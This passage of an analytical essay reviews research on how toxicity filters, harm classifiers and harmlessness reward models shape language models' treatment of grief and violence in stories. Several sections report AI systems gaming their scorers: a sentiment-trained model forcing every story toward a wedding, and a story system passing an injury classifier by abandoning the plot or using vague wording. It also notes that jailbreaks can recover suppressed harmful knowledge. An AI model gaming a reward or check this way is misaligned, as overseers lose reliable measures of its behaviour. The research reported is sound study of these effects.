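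This improves on a single harm score, but it is still unclear where the mother's memoir belongs. The examples of topical pages are mostly neutral reports, academic studies and educational material. A memoir written in grief and fury is none of these, but it does not promote violence either.

Two experts labeled 491 web pages to test the scheme. GPT-4o then looked for the toxic ones, following detailed instructions. Precision is the share of flagged pages that were toxic, and recall is the share of toxic pages that it flagged.

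| Method and subject | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, all subjects | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, all subjects | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o, hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, self-inflicted harm | 0.59 | 0.83 |

The instructions worked much less well with three other models, so the scheme's accuracy depended heavily on the model applying it. The self-harm result is also uncertain because only 12 test pages were toxic in that category.

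Mendu and colleagues attribute the weak results on hate and violence to pages that only report an incident, as sentence A does. HarmFormer, a smaller and cheaper classifier that they trained on GPT-4o's labels, had the same problem. Measured against those labels, its precision for hate and violence was 0.59 and its recall was 0.44, and most of its false positives were reports. HarmFormer also reads at most 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), so it cannot process a whole memoir at once.

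Mistakes about reports matter more in real training data than in the test because toxic pages are rarer there, just as rare abuse made most flags wrong in the grief forum. By GPT-4o's labels, 0.3% of pages in FineWeb, a popular training collection, are toxic under hate and violence, while 3.5% are topical. A filter that mistook one in ten topical pages for toxic ones would remove more harmless pages (0.35% of the collection) than there are toxic pages.

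### What a filtered model loses

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* measured some of the drawbacks of filtering. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on C4 filtered at several thresholds. They then compared them on about 30 sets of questions, mostly unrelated to toxicity.

| Perspective threshold | Text kept | Average change in question answering |
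|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Heavier filtering also made models worse at recognising toxic text, though they produced less of it. Having less text to learn from may explain some of the loss in question answering, but it cannot explain all of it. When the researchers instead removed the 8% of text with the lowest toxicity scores, question answering improved by 1.7%.

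Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided this problem by keeping the amount of clean text constant. They trained models with a billion parameters on C4 and added text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Models that had seen more 4chan text were better at detecting toxicity. They also wrote more toxic text at first, but were easier to stop from doing so.

Training on 10% toxic data raised the average toxicity of a model's output on one set of prompts from 41.4 to 49.5 on a 100-point scale. But after Li and colleagues weakly adjusted the models' internal numbers to steer them away from toxicity, the score fell to 36.3 for the model trained only on clean text and to 16.3 for the one trained partly on 4chan. The benefit began to shrink when toxic data exceeded 10%. These results support keeping some abuse in the training data, but they don't address whether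 to keep testimony. The toxicity scores also come from Perspective, so the lower scores may partly reflect less writing about painful subjects.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) removed the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful from a small training collection. This made the model significantly less biased, but it performed slightly worse. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less, so in this case the drop in performance came from having less text, regardless of its content. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that a model with a billion parameters learned best from unfiltered web text, but it tested filters for low-quality text, so it is weak evidence about filters for harm.

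None of these experiments measures how well a model understands victims or suffering. The tests of toxicity recognition come closest, but a model can learn to recognise toxic text without learning anything about a victim's grief. A more direct test would remove testimony from one copy of a training collection and an equal amount of other text from a second copy, then train a model on each. Researchers could ask both models what the people in unfamiliar stories had lost, whom the narrators blamed and what might help.

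It is also unclear how much testimony the filters remove. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* comes closest to counting it. Its two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that four pretraining filters flagged, and they gave first-person testimony as a reason to keep 16 of the 500 sentences they read. But the researchers chose many of the sentences because the filters and guard models disagreed on them, so these figures do not show how often filters make mistakes on ordinary web text.

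### The case for filtering

Most people who defend filtering doubt that later training can fix everything. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that once a model has learned harmful material, post-training mostly hides it, and users can find ways to bring it back. Li and colleagues accept that post-training leaves this knowledge in place, but draw the opposite conclusion. If the model will learn about toxicity anyway, they would prefer that it learn a clear concept of toxicity that developers can suppress.

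Which side is right may depend on who controls the finished model. A company that runs its own model can steer it and check its output with a guard model. Once developers release a model's weights, anyone can remove its safety training, so Arnett and colleagues argue that safety for open models must begin with the training data.

Maini and colleagues scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 with two classifiers and used the higher score, which catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. They then rewrote much of the risky material, tagged harmful passages, and added examples of refusals and moral lessons. Attempts to make a model trained on this data produce harmful answers succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. Its scores on standard benchmarks did not drop, though it refused somewhat more harmless requests.

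The improvement came from all the changes combined, so it is not evidence that deletion alone works. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern with text about AI systems. Adding documents about well-behaved systems improved a model's behaviour more than only removing discussion of badly behaved ones. Neither result shows that deleting accounts of suffering makes a model safer.

Rewriting a text keeps more of it than deletion does, but can still lose what happened to the victims. One of Maini and colleagues' examples begins with the caption of a postcard showing three Black victims of a lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. The caption describes such postcards as popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a parent explains to a child that lynchings were very hurtful and often connected to racism. The printed part of the conversation leaves out the town, the year, the victims'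 race and the souvenirs, and adds that the people were hanging from trees, a detail not in the caption. A model trained on this version would learn that lynching was wrong, but less about the people who were killed and those who bought the postcards.

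## What harmlessness training does to stories about suffering

Pretraining data limits what a model can learn about suffering, but post-training also affects what it writes when someone asks for a story. Suppose a novelist asks an assistant to continue the story of the burned village. The assistant could describe the funeral, skip ahead to the villagers rebuilding their houses, or have a neighbour run up with news that the boys escaped. None of these continuations harms anyone, but harmlessness training can still make some much more likely than others.

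### How a score becomes a reward

Developers often begin by having annotators compare two possible replies to a request and choose the better one by a rule such as "pick the less harmful reply". A reward model learns from these choices to give each reply a score, called its reward, that is usually higher for chosen replies than for rejected ones. Training then makes the assistant more likely to give high-scoring replies and less likely to give low-scoring ones.

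Developers commonly limit how far the assistant can move from the model they started with. Under one standard form of this limit, the ideal result of training is:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A larger β keeps the assistant closer to the original model. Suppose the original model would write the funeral 80% of the time and the boys' escape 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the escape one point higher. The probability of the escape rises to about 40% if β is 1 and to 93% if β is 0.25.

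A filter passes every text that scores below its threshold, so small differences in score between acceptable texts have no effect. When the score is used as a reward, those differences influence training. Funeral scenes could almost disappear from the assistant's stories even if no annotator had ever called one harmful.

Whether the escape earns that extra point depends on what the annotators had to compare. The escape would win easily if they were choosing the more positive continuation, but they would have no good reason to prefer either if they were choosing the less harmful one. If the task still forced a choice, some might pick the scene they enjoyed more, and the reward model would learn their taste as part of harmlessness.

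### Rewards for happy stories

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment in deliberately training a model to write happy text. Workers saw a book excerpt with four possible continuations and were asked to reward the "positive and happy" ones. About 5,000 judgments were enough to train the model, and using 20,000 made little difference.

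The researchers also trained a model using a sentiment classifier for reviews as the reward. Workers preferred the writing of the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases, probably because "positive" in a review usually means that the writer recommends something, while in a story it has more to do with what happens to the characters. A model can therefore learn quite different ways of writing from two rewards that are both called positive sentiment.

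In another task, workers rewarded continuations that were "vividly descriptive". That reward does not particularly steer a model away from a funeral scene, since a vivid description of two small coffins could score higher than a dull description of a feast. Both tasks used the same training method, so any pressure toward happy endings came from the question the workers answered.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes a model that OpenAI researchers accidentally trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. The model ended every story at a wedding party, however the story began. The plot usually got there in a sensible way, but at least once the model broke off the story and started an unrelated one about a wedding. The sentiment scorer probably gave weddings higher scores than other happy events, which would have made a wedding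 the most rewarded ending for any opening.

This is an anecdote about one early model, and its developers were rewarding happiness rather than harmlessness. It is still a useful extreme case, because the model avoided sad plots without being told to, since they scored lower than weddings.

### How much sentiment affects a harmlessness reward

A reward model trained to recognise harmlessness may also reward cheerfulness. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) measured this in *SEAL*, using a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The model's training data included 160,800 pairs of replies from Anthropic, in which people had chosen replies for being helpful or harmless.

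GPT-4 Turbo labeled every reply for features such as harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence, and also labeled its sentiment as negative, neutral or positive. Revel and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each feature adds to the reward when the other features stay the same:

reward = effect of the prompt + Σ (*β* × feature) + error

Here each *β* is the number of points a feature adds and is unrelated to the β in the earlier formula. The researchers ran the same analysis on an earlier reward model that OpenAssistant had trained without Anthropic's data.

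| Feature of the reply | Points added, earlier model | Points added, with Anthropic's data |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Sentiment, per step | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Creative | −0.31 | −0.38 |

The sentiment figure covers one step on a three-level scale, so going from negative to positive takes two steps and adds about 1.5 points, nearly three-quarters of the difference between a harmful reply and a harmless one. Harmlessness still matters more, since a sad but harmless reply would score about half a point higher than a cheerful but harmful one if they were otherwise alike. But when two replies are equally harmless, the cheerful one has a large advantage.

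The earlier model already had most of this advantage. Adding Anthropic's data greatly changed the reward for harmlessness but raised the sentiment figure only from 0.59 to 0.77. The reward for cheerfulness may have come mainly from the other training data, which consisted of answers to questions, summaries and synthetic instructions. Removing biased harmlessness comparisons might therefore leave much of that reward in place.

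The comparisons often gave the reward model little to learn from. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two replies in 73% of the pairs, so many of the human choices may have come down to chance or taste. The chosen replies were slightly more positive on average than the rejected ones. After training, the reward model still scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of pairs.

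Revel and colleagues also had a language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Among replies whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had stayed the same, changes in sentiment significantly predicted the new disagreements, but changes in coherence and eloquence did not. The odds of a new disagreement rose by roughly 10% to 13% when rewording made the chosen reply less positive or the rejected reply more positive. The effect is small, but it is better evidence than the regression alone because the rewording was meant to change only the style.

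These estimates are uncertain. When Revel and colleagues had two smaller language models repeat some of the labeling, the models mostly agreed with GPT-4 Turbo about harmlessness, but their sentiment labels were sometimes unrelated to its labels. The instructions did not define sentiment, so a labeler could count a bad event, a sad tone or a hostile opinion as negative. Only about 4% of the replies were creative writing, and the reward model was small by current standards. The results show that rewarding harmlessness can also reward cheerfulness, but the effect on stories could be much larger or smaller than estimated.

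### Labels for injuries and for positions on violence

Developers can train a classifier on labels that have little to do with sentiment. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes how Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a system that would continue stories without anyone getting hurt. The researchers had a language model continue passages from fan fiction and trained a classifier on human labels for whether a continuation contained an injury. The system could then write many continuations and keep one that the classifier scored as safe, so the classifier could change the story even if the language model wasn't retrained.

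An injury label records whether an injury occurs, regardless of how much sympathy anyone shows. Sentence A describes two deaths, so it would count as an injury even in a sympathetic memoir. Sentence E describes no injury, so a character could say it at the funeral without breaking the rule. This was reasonable for Redwood's purpose of testing whether a classifier could learn one rule extremely reliably, but it would be a poor way to choose stories that treat victims with respect.

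Even this rule was hard to write down. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an Astral Codex Ten essay about the project, describes an eight-page document on difficult cases, in which injuries to vampires and dragons counted but injuries to zombies and skeletons did not.

The classifier also had a loophole similar to the wedding-party one. In one demonstration, the system had to continue a story in which a plane had dropped a nuclear bomb. The only sample continuation that passed was an author's note about writing fan fiction for the first time, which contained no injury but abandoned the story.

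Gentle wording could lower the score too. "A flower of light formed, its petals spreading through the air" implied that the bomb had exploded, but the classifier gave it only a 38% chance of being violent. That was still far above the 0.8% limit, and the essay's author needed many more changes before an explosion scored below it. If developers used such a score as a reward, a model might learn to describe deaths in vague, pretty language rather than avoid them. Readers could then find it harder to tell what had happened to the victims.

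In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, OpenAI researchers Solaiman and Dennison (2021) instead wrote down the positions a model should take on eight topics. For example, it should oppose violence and threats, and encourage people at risk to seek help from the authorities. They then trained versions of GPT-3 on 80 questions with answers that followed these positions. GPT-3 learned by imitating the answers, without a reward model.

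A position on violence allows a model to describe violence. An answer could give a full account of how soldiers burned a village, as long as it didn't take their side. The researchers included bereavement in their longer list of sensitive topics but did not write a separate position on it.

Human raters judged from 1 to 5 how well the answers to new questions matched the positions, and Perspective scored the same answers for toxicity. Training improved both measures, most of all in the largest model. The two measures could still conflict over a grim but compassionate answer, because raters would judge its position while Perspective might rate it as toxic for its violent words. Average scores don't show how often this happened.

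Fiction is harder to judge by its open opposition to harm than answers to questions are. Someone who asks whether violence is acceptable can expect the answer to oppose it, but a narrator may report a massacre without comment because the author trusts readers to be horrified. A rater looking for open opposition could mark that story down. A model trained on such ratings might learn to have a character in every violent story explain that the violence is wrong.

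### One model's stories at four stages of training

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, measured directly how post-training changes stories. They used OLMo, an open model with 32 billion parameters, because its developers had released versions from four stages of training:

- **Base:** the model after pretraining.
- **SFT (supervised fine-tuning):** the model after it had also learned from example replies.
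- **DPO (direct preference optimization):** the model after further training on pairs of better and worse replies.
- **RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards):** the finished model, after training with rewards for answers that can be checked.

The human stories came from three collections. The largest had 3,023 stories that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019. Another had 230 stories that recruited writers wrote from prompts and revised in workshops, and the third had 100 stories from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish.

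Li and colleagues cut each story off after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences. Every version of OLMo wrote five continuations from each point, and the researchers compared them with the human author's ending. An emotion classifier gave each sentence one of 28 labels, which the researchers combined into broader groups. "Conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, and "sadness and loss" covers sadness, grief, disappointment and remorse.

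This table gives the percentage of sentences in each group for the *New Yorker* stories. A small group of other emotions is left out.

| Emotion | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Fear and anxiety | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
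| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The finished model wrote far fewer sentences expressing conflict or surprise than the human authors did, and many more neutral ones. But it wrote slightly more expressing sadness and fear, which is evidence against the idea that post-training removes sorrow from stories. In a story about the burned village, the mother might still weep, but fewer people would shout at the soldiers or quarrel with her about her drinking.

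The conflict group includes both anger at the people who hurt a victim and contempt for the victim. A drop from 20.0% to 7.7% could therefore mean less cruelty, less outrage at cruelty or both. Telling them apart would require labeling the target of each emotion.

#### When the changes happened

Conflict fell most at the SFT stage, before OLMo had trained on any pairs of better and worse replies. If that drop was real, imitating example replies reduced conflict more than learning from preferences did. Surprise and curiosity fell most at the DPO stage, so learning from preferences may have affected them more than imitation did. The final stage changed little.

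The step from Base to SFT is the hardest to interpret because the prompt also changed. The base model saw only the beginning of the story, while the later versions received instructions to continue it in the same style. The base model's sentences in the *New Yorker* continuations also averaged about 41 words, compared with about 16 for the human authors. Each sentence got one label, so a long sentence with a single angry phrase could count entirely as conflict. The later versions all received the same instructions, so comparisons among them are more reliable.

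#### Variety between and within stories

Post-training made the stories more regular in other ways. Human authors often stay on one subject for several sentences and then jump to another. In the finished model's *New Yorker* continuations, the size of these jumps varied 22% less relative to their average. The model's style varied about half as much from story to story as the human authors' style did.

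The *New Yorker* stories changed the most. In the human endings, conflict and surprise together made up 41.0% of the sentences in those stories, compared with 26.5% in the workshop stories and 23.2% in the StoryStar stories. The gap between the highest and lowest collections shrank from 17.8 percentage points in the human endings to 3.3 in the finished model's. A novelist with an unusually harsh style would probably notice the change more than someone who writes like the average website contributor.

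Li and colleagues reject the explanation that post-training just acts like a good editor, who might also cut angry outbursts and sudden changes of subject. Their reason is that professional editors had already worked on the *New Yorker* stories, which the finished model matched worst. But they did not ask readers which endings they preferred, so their results don't show that the model's endings were less moving.

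The researchers also compared the pretrained and finished versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 on all three collections. The finished version had less conflict and surprise in all nine comparisons, so the pattern is probably not peculiar to OLMo.

#### What the emotion classifier missed

The classifier learned from literary sentences that GPT-5.5 had labeled. On 1,000 test sentences sorted into conflict, surprise, neutral and everything else, its labels matched GPT-5.5's 66% of the time. It missed all four sentences labeled as grief. This may not affect the results much, because a grief sentence mislabeled as sadness still ends up in the right group, but four examples are too few to tell.

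The classifier also recognised only one of the 19 sentences labelled as caring, which is a more serious problem for measuring sympathy. A narrator could become much more or less tender toward the mother with little change in the "warmth" figures.

Li and colleagues argue that the classifier's mistakes make the difference between human and model stories look smaller than it is. When they simulated such mistakes, a true gap of about 20 percentage points in conflict and surprise shrank to about 10. The argument is convincing if the classifier makes the same mistakes with both kinds of writing, but would be weaker if it recognised, say, anger much less reliably in a model's prose than in a human author's.

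#### Possible causes

None of the stages consists only of harmlessness training, so we cannot tell from the study whether a harm label caused any of the changes. Li and colleagues suggest other possible causes. Annotators may prefer conventional writing, example replies may contain too much practical prose, and reward models may give higher scores to what most people like than to what literary readers like. The researchers also cite work that traced recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories to preference data.

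A change in a model's writing can be real but attributed to the wrong kind of training. Conjecture's post originally attributed the repetitive answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to training on human feedback. According to a later note, the model had probably not been trained that way, although the observations about its answers still stood. Flat stories could likewise have a cause that nobody has tested.

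### Flawed and villainous characters

Stories about victims often need characters who hurt them. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could play 800 fictional characters, from Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* to Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel young king in *Game of Thrones*. Each prompt described the character and the scene and instructed the model to respond as an expert actor.

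A language model then looked for speech, actions or thoughts that did not fit the character. It rated each inconsistency from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe), and the final score was:

score = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*M* + 0.15*T*

Here *D* is the sum of the ratings, *M* is the highest single rating, and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. There were 200 characters of each type.

| Type of character | Average score |
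|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Models played flawed but good characters almost as well as moral paragons. The mother in sentence D, a grieving woman who drinks and lies, would probably count as flawed but good, so the results give little reason to doubt that models can portray her. The largest drop came with egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wanting to hurt anyone.

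That drop of 0.43 points amounts to less than one extra minor mistake per egoist on average, since a single minor inconsistency lowers the score by at least half a point. But the pattern was consistent across the models tested and stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions from "you are playing" a character to "you are" the character.

Models had particular trouble playing deceitful and manipulative characters, and often made them openly aggressive instead. An officer who burns a village and then calmly lies to the survivors would be harder for a model to play than one who shouts. This could weaken a story about suffering without making it kinder to the victims, because readers would learn less about how the victims were deceived. Reward models that penalise a character's lies as if the assistant were telling them would also fail to distinguish the character from the author.

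Yi and colleagues blame safety training, since the difficult traits conflict with what developers teach assistants about honesty and kindness. They report that some models with especially strong safety training played villains disproportionately badly. Their explanation is plausible, but finished models differ in many ways besides safety training. Villains may also be harder to play because they often hide their motives. Only 2.6% of the characters in the researchers' full collection were villains, and if models see similarly few in training, they could be worse at playing them for lack of practice.

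### Whether helpfulness training reduces compassion

A model can become less compassionate even if nobody labels compassion as harmful. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a small Llama model further trained on 3,000 synthetic examples of compassion toward animals. They trained one copy on 5,000 general helpfulness examples and another on 5,000 programming examples. Another language model then scored how much moral consideration the copies gave animals in their answers to 30 English questions.

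The original model scored 60.2%. The copy trained on helpfulness fell to 35.7%, while the copy trained on programming scored 65.2%, which was not significantly different from the original. In one question, a farmer asks how to deal with wild horses damaging pastures. The helpfulness-trained copy recommended culling and fences, and gave a budget. The programming-trained copy also suggested culling, but discussed whether it could be done humanely and offered alternatives such as fertility control.

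Helpfulness training examples seldom mention an animal's suffering unless the user has asked about it, so a model that imitates them may learn to leave the subject out. If this also happens with people, a model could write less about a victim's feelings because its example replies were practical and brief, rather than because a reward model had scored grief as harmful.

The evidence about compassion for people is less consistent and therefore weak. On 67 English scenarios that tested moral reasoning more generally, the helpfulness-trained copy scored 46.4% and the programming-trained copy 71.9%. In one scenario, someone kept snapping at a grandmother with dementia. The helpfulness-trained copy described her repeated questions mainly as a clinical problem, while the programming-trained copy discussed what she might be afraid of. But in a second evaluation that added Malay and Hindi scenarios,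 the gap on the 67 English ones was only 2.8 percentage points and was not statistically significant.

The loss of compassion for animals could also be part of a general decline. The helpfulness-trained copy scored 22% on the test's control questions, compared with 56% for the original model, and its training data had known problems such as poorly written answers. The experiment had no copy trained on a third subject, so the programming examples may have preserved compassion rather than the helpfulness examples reducing it. Training another copy on mathematics or ordinary web text would help distinguish these possibilities.

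Seawell and colleagues repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scored the answers. The compassion score fell to 15.4% after helpfulness training and to 30.3% after programming training. But the copy trained for helpfulness got its rewards from the same OpenAssistant model that Revel and colleagues had studied. They estimated that this model rewards harmlessness more than helpfulness and also rewards positive sentiment. The lower score could therefore have come from any of these rewards.

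To separate them, researchers could train several copies of one model on the same requests, changing only what the reward model scores. It would score one copy on helpfulness alone, another on helpfulness and harmlessness, and a third on helpfulness and positive sentiment. Each copy could then continue the story of the burned village, and readers who didn't know which copy wrote which ending could judge how each ending treated the mother.

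## Labels that record the target and the attitude

Filters, moderation systems and reward models all learn from labels, so better labels could improve all of them. If annotators recorded whom a writer defends and whom the writer attacks, a funeral scene would no longer need to get the same score as an insult. Several research groups have built such labels by replacing the single score with several questions about each text.

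These labels can separate empathy from hostility only if four conditions hold. The label must record the difference, the text must show it (since annotators cannot ask the writer), annotators must usually agree on it, and a model must be able to learn it from their examples. Meeting one condition does not guarantee the others. For example, "Does the writer despise the mother?" is the right question to ask about sentence D, but annotators cannot answer it from the text.

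### Attitudes implied by verbs

A writer's choice of verb can imply an attitude. Writing that x "violated" y suggests that x did wrong and that y deserves sympathy. In *Connotation Frames*, Rashkin, Singh and Choi (2015) turned such implications into nine labels per verb, each positive, neutral or negative. Three labels record the writer's attitude toward the one who acts, the writer's attitude toward the one acted on, and the attitude between those two. The other six record whether the event is good or bad for each of the two, whether each has value, and how each probably feels.

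*A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) uses the sentence "A violently attacked B" to show why it helps to record the target of an attitude. The words are very negative, so averaging their valences would make the sentence look hostile to B as well as A. In the connotation frame for "attack", the writer's view is −0.6 toward the attacker and 0.23 toward the victim. Scores for the 900 verbs in the published list run from −0.87 to 0.8, so the first score is strongly negative and the second is weakly positive.

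The frames therefore record the right difference, but they describe only verbs, not whole sentences. The victim of an attack gets 0.23 whether the writer is grieving, indifferent or pleased. The method also needs a subject, a verb and an object. In sentence A it could score the soldiers and the village, but "her two sons died" has no object, so the sons would get no score. In sentence E, the frame for "lose" might suggest sympathy for the women, as the frame for "suffer" does, although "deserve" shows that the writer wants the loss.

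Annotators found the task hard. Crowd workers labeled 1,000 common verbs, each in five very short sentences. When two workers judged the writer's view of the person or thing acted on, they gave the same answer 75.6% of the time and opposite answers less than 5% of the time. But negative answers were rare, so many matches would have occurred by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged only 0.25 across all the questions. A model then predicted the labels of verbs outside its training data with 68% accuracy, compared with 64% for copying the labels of the three most similar verbs.

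### Regard for a person

In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) judged whole sentences to find out whether language models portray some groups worse than others. They found that sentiment was a poor guide. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" is sad but makes the reader think well of XYZ, while "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but makes the reader think badly of XYZ. They used the term "regard" for the opinion of a person that a sentence gives the reader.

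Their instructions explicitly cover bad things that happen to people. If a neighbour murders XYZ, regard for XYZ does not change, because the murder is not a characteristic of XYZ. The instructions also distinguish being laid off, which is usually beyond a person's control, from being fired, which usually reflects something the person did. Under these instructions, the deaths in sentence A would not count against the mother or her sons.

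Regard does not separate D from E, though. Annotators judged how a sentence affects most people's opinion of XYZ, with instructions to assume some truth in what the speaker says. "She drank through the funeral" lowers most people's opinion of the mother even if her best friend wrote it. This measure suits a study of how models portray groups, but a harm filter that removed every text with negative regard would remove honest accounts of flawed people along with text that expresses contempt for them.

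Three annotators labeled the regard in each of 360 sentences, and Sheng and colleagues kept the 302 that most annotators labeled positive, negative or neutral. For those three categories, agreement corrected for chance was 0.67, slightly higher than the 0.60 for sentiment. A small classifier matched the annotators' regard labels on nearly 80% of the test sentences, but the test set had only 30 sentences.

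Regard and sentiment were strongly correlated in this dataset (0.82), but the sentences all began with phrases such as "XYZ was known for" or "XYZ worked as", so most of them described reputations and jobs. The correlation was 0.95 for reputations and 0.70 for jobs. It could well be lower for testimony, where writers describe terrible things happening to people they love, so the distinction may matter more there.

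### Ten questions about hate speech

Annotators who are asked only for a general impression have to decide for themselves how insults, threats and sadness should count. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) instead uses ten questions about each comment. One is about sentiment, and the others cover respect, insult, humiliation, status, attack or defence, dehumanization, violence, genocide and whether the comment is hate speech. The dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, contains 50,070 comments labelled by 11,143 annotators.

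A statistical model combines the answers into one score per comment:

log [P(answer *k*) / P(answer *k* − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side compares the chance of a given answer with the chance of the next less hateful one. It rises with θ, the hatefulness of the comment. It falls with δ, which is high for questions that only extreme comments trigger, such as the one about genocide, and with α, which is high for annotators who are slow to call anything hateful. The last term, τₖ, reflects how hard that answer is to reach. Raising θ by 1 multiplies the odds of the more hateful answer by about 2.7, and raising α by 1 cancels this exactly.

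Kennedy and colleagues conclude that annotators do not have to give the same answers, as long as each is consistent, because the model can correct for strictness. This is a good reason not to require agreement when one annotator is only harsher than another. The correction does not help when two equally strict annotators read sentence D differently, one as a tender memory and the other as an accusation.

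The scale runs from calls for genocide to supportive speech, with neutral comments in between. Counterspeech falls on the supportive side, so a reply that defends Muslims should score far from an attack on them even if it repeats some of the same words. If annotators mark B as negative in sentiment but give the most harmless answer to the other nine questions, its score should stay low, because one answer in ten has limited influence.

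The ten separate answers may be more useful to a filter than the combined score. When the same annotators answer the same questions, a model of this kind bases the score only on the sum of the answers, so comments with quite different answers can get the same score. The scale also covers only hostility to protected groups, such as women or immigrants, so it could miss an attack on the mother alone.

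A language model trained on the ten answers predicted the combined scores with a correlation of 0.84. Jigsaw's toxicity model, which was not trained on these labels, had a correlation of 0.66 with the same scores. The dataset provides little evidence about grief. Kennedy and colleagues chose comments partly by how likely they were to mention an identity group and how hateful they seemed, so it probably includes few from mourners.

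#### Agreement without a working scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave the ten questions to nine recent language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine chose hateful answers more readily than the median human annotator. They were especially likely to call a comment hate speech, but generally less likely than expected to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read the severe questions literally and apply the overall label broadly. This is a reason to ask narrow questions, because things like an angry tone can more easily affect the answer when the label is broad.

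The models also agreed with each other on questions that measured poorly, so high agreement does not show that annotators are measuring the right thing. Their alpha for violence was 0.76, which many researchers would accept. Yet the five possible answers did not line up in order of hatefulness, so a stronger answer was not a reliable sign of a more violent comment.

The order of the questions also affected the answers. When Sachdeva and Boudol asked about genocide first and sentiment last, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to choose hateful answers. All nine were more likely to choose hateful answers for comments about Muslims than the human-based scale predicted, and they were generally less likely to do so for comments about gay people. A developer who replaces one vague question with ten precise ones still has to check each one for bias.

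### Compassion as a separate score

*Google's Jigsaw subsidiary adds AI tools to build a nicer internet* (April 2024) reported that Jigsaw had added experimental "bridging attributes" to Perspective. These scored comments for good qualities, including compassion, and websites could use them to promote helpful comments. If B scored high on both compassion and toxicity, a site could have a moderator check it before removing it.

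*Annotator in the Loop* (2024) describes a related dataset that labels compassion, moral outrage, respect, curiosity, reasoning and alienation separately, so a furious comment in defence of a victim can be labelled as both compassion and moral outrage. Annotators discussed difficult examples with each other in repeated sessions, and their agreement was higher than with traditional methods.

However, these labels describe the whole comment and do not record who receives the compassion. "Those poor soldiers, having to deal with women like her" is compassionate toward the soldiers and contemptuous of the mother. A site that exempted compassionate comments from removal could keep this one. Perspective's closure this month ends its scoring, but the labeled comments are still public.

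### Directed Social Regard

*Directed Social Regard* (Friedman, Wheelock and colleagues, 2026) scores every person, group and topic in a text separately on three dimensions, each from −1 to 1. The dimensions draw partly on the psychologist Albert Bandura's work on how people excuse harm, for example by blaming the victim.

| Dimension | What it records | Annotator agreement | Best model's R² |
|---|---|---|---|
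| Oppose–advocate | Whether the author wants to hinder or defend the target | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Harmful–helpful | Whether the author thinks the target harms or helps others | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Victimized–aided | Whether the author thinks others harm or help the target | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Agreement here means Krippendorff's alpha. R² measures how well a model predicts the human scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average score.

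One of the paper's examples is "How can they do this to the children??" A sentiment classifier would label the whole sentence negative. The Directed Social Regard system first finds the targets, marking "they" and "children" as characters and "do this" as a topic. It then scores "they" as opposed and harmful, both at a little over half the maximum strength, and as neutral on victimization. It scores "children" as advocated and victimized. These labels show that the sentence expresses anger on the children's behalf.

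#### How the researchers made the labels

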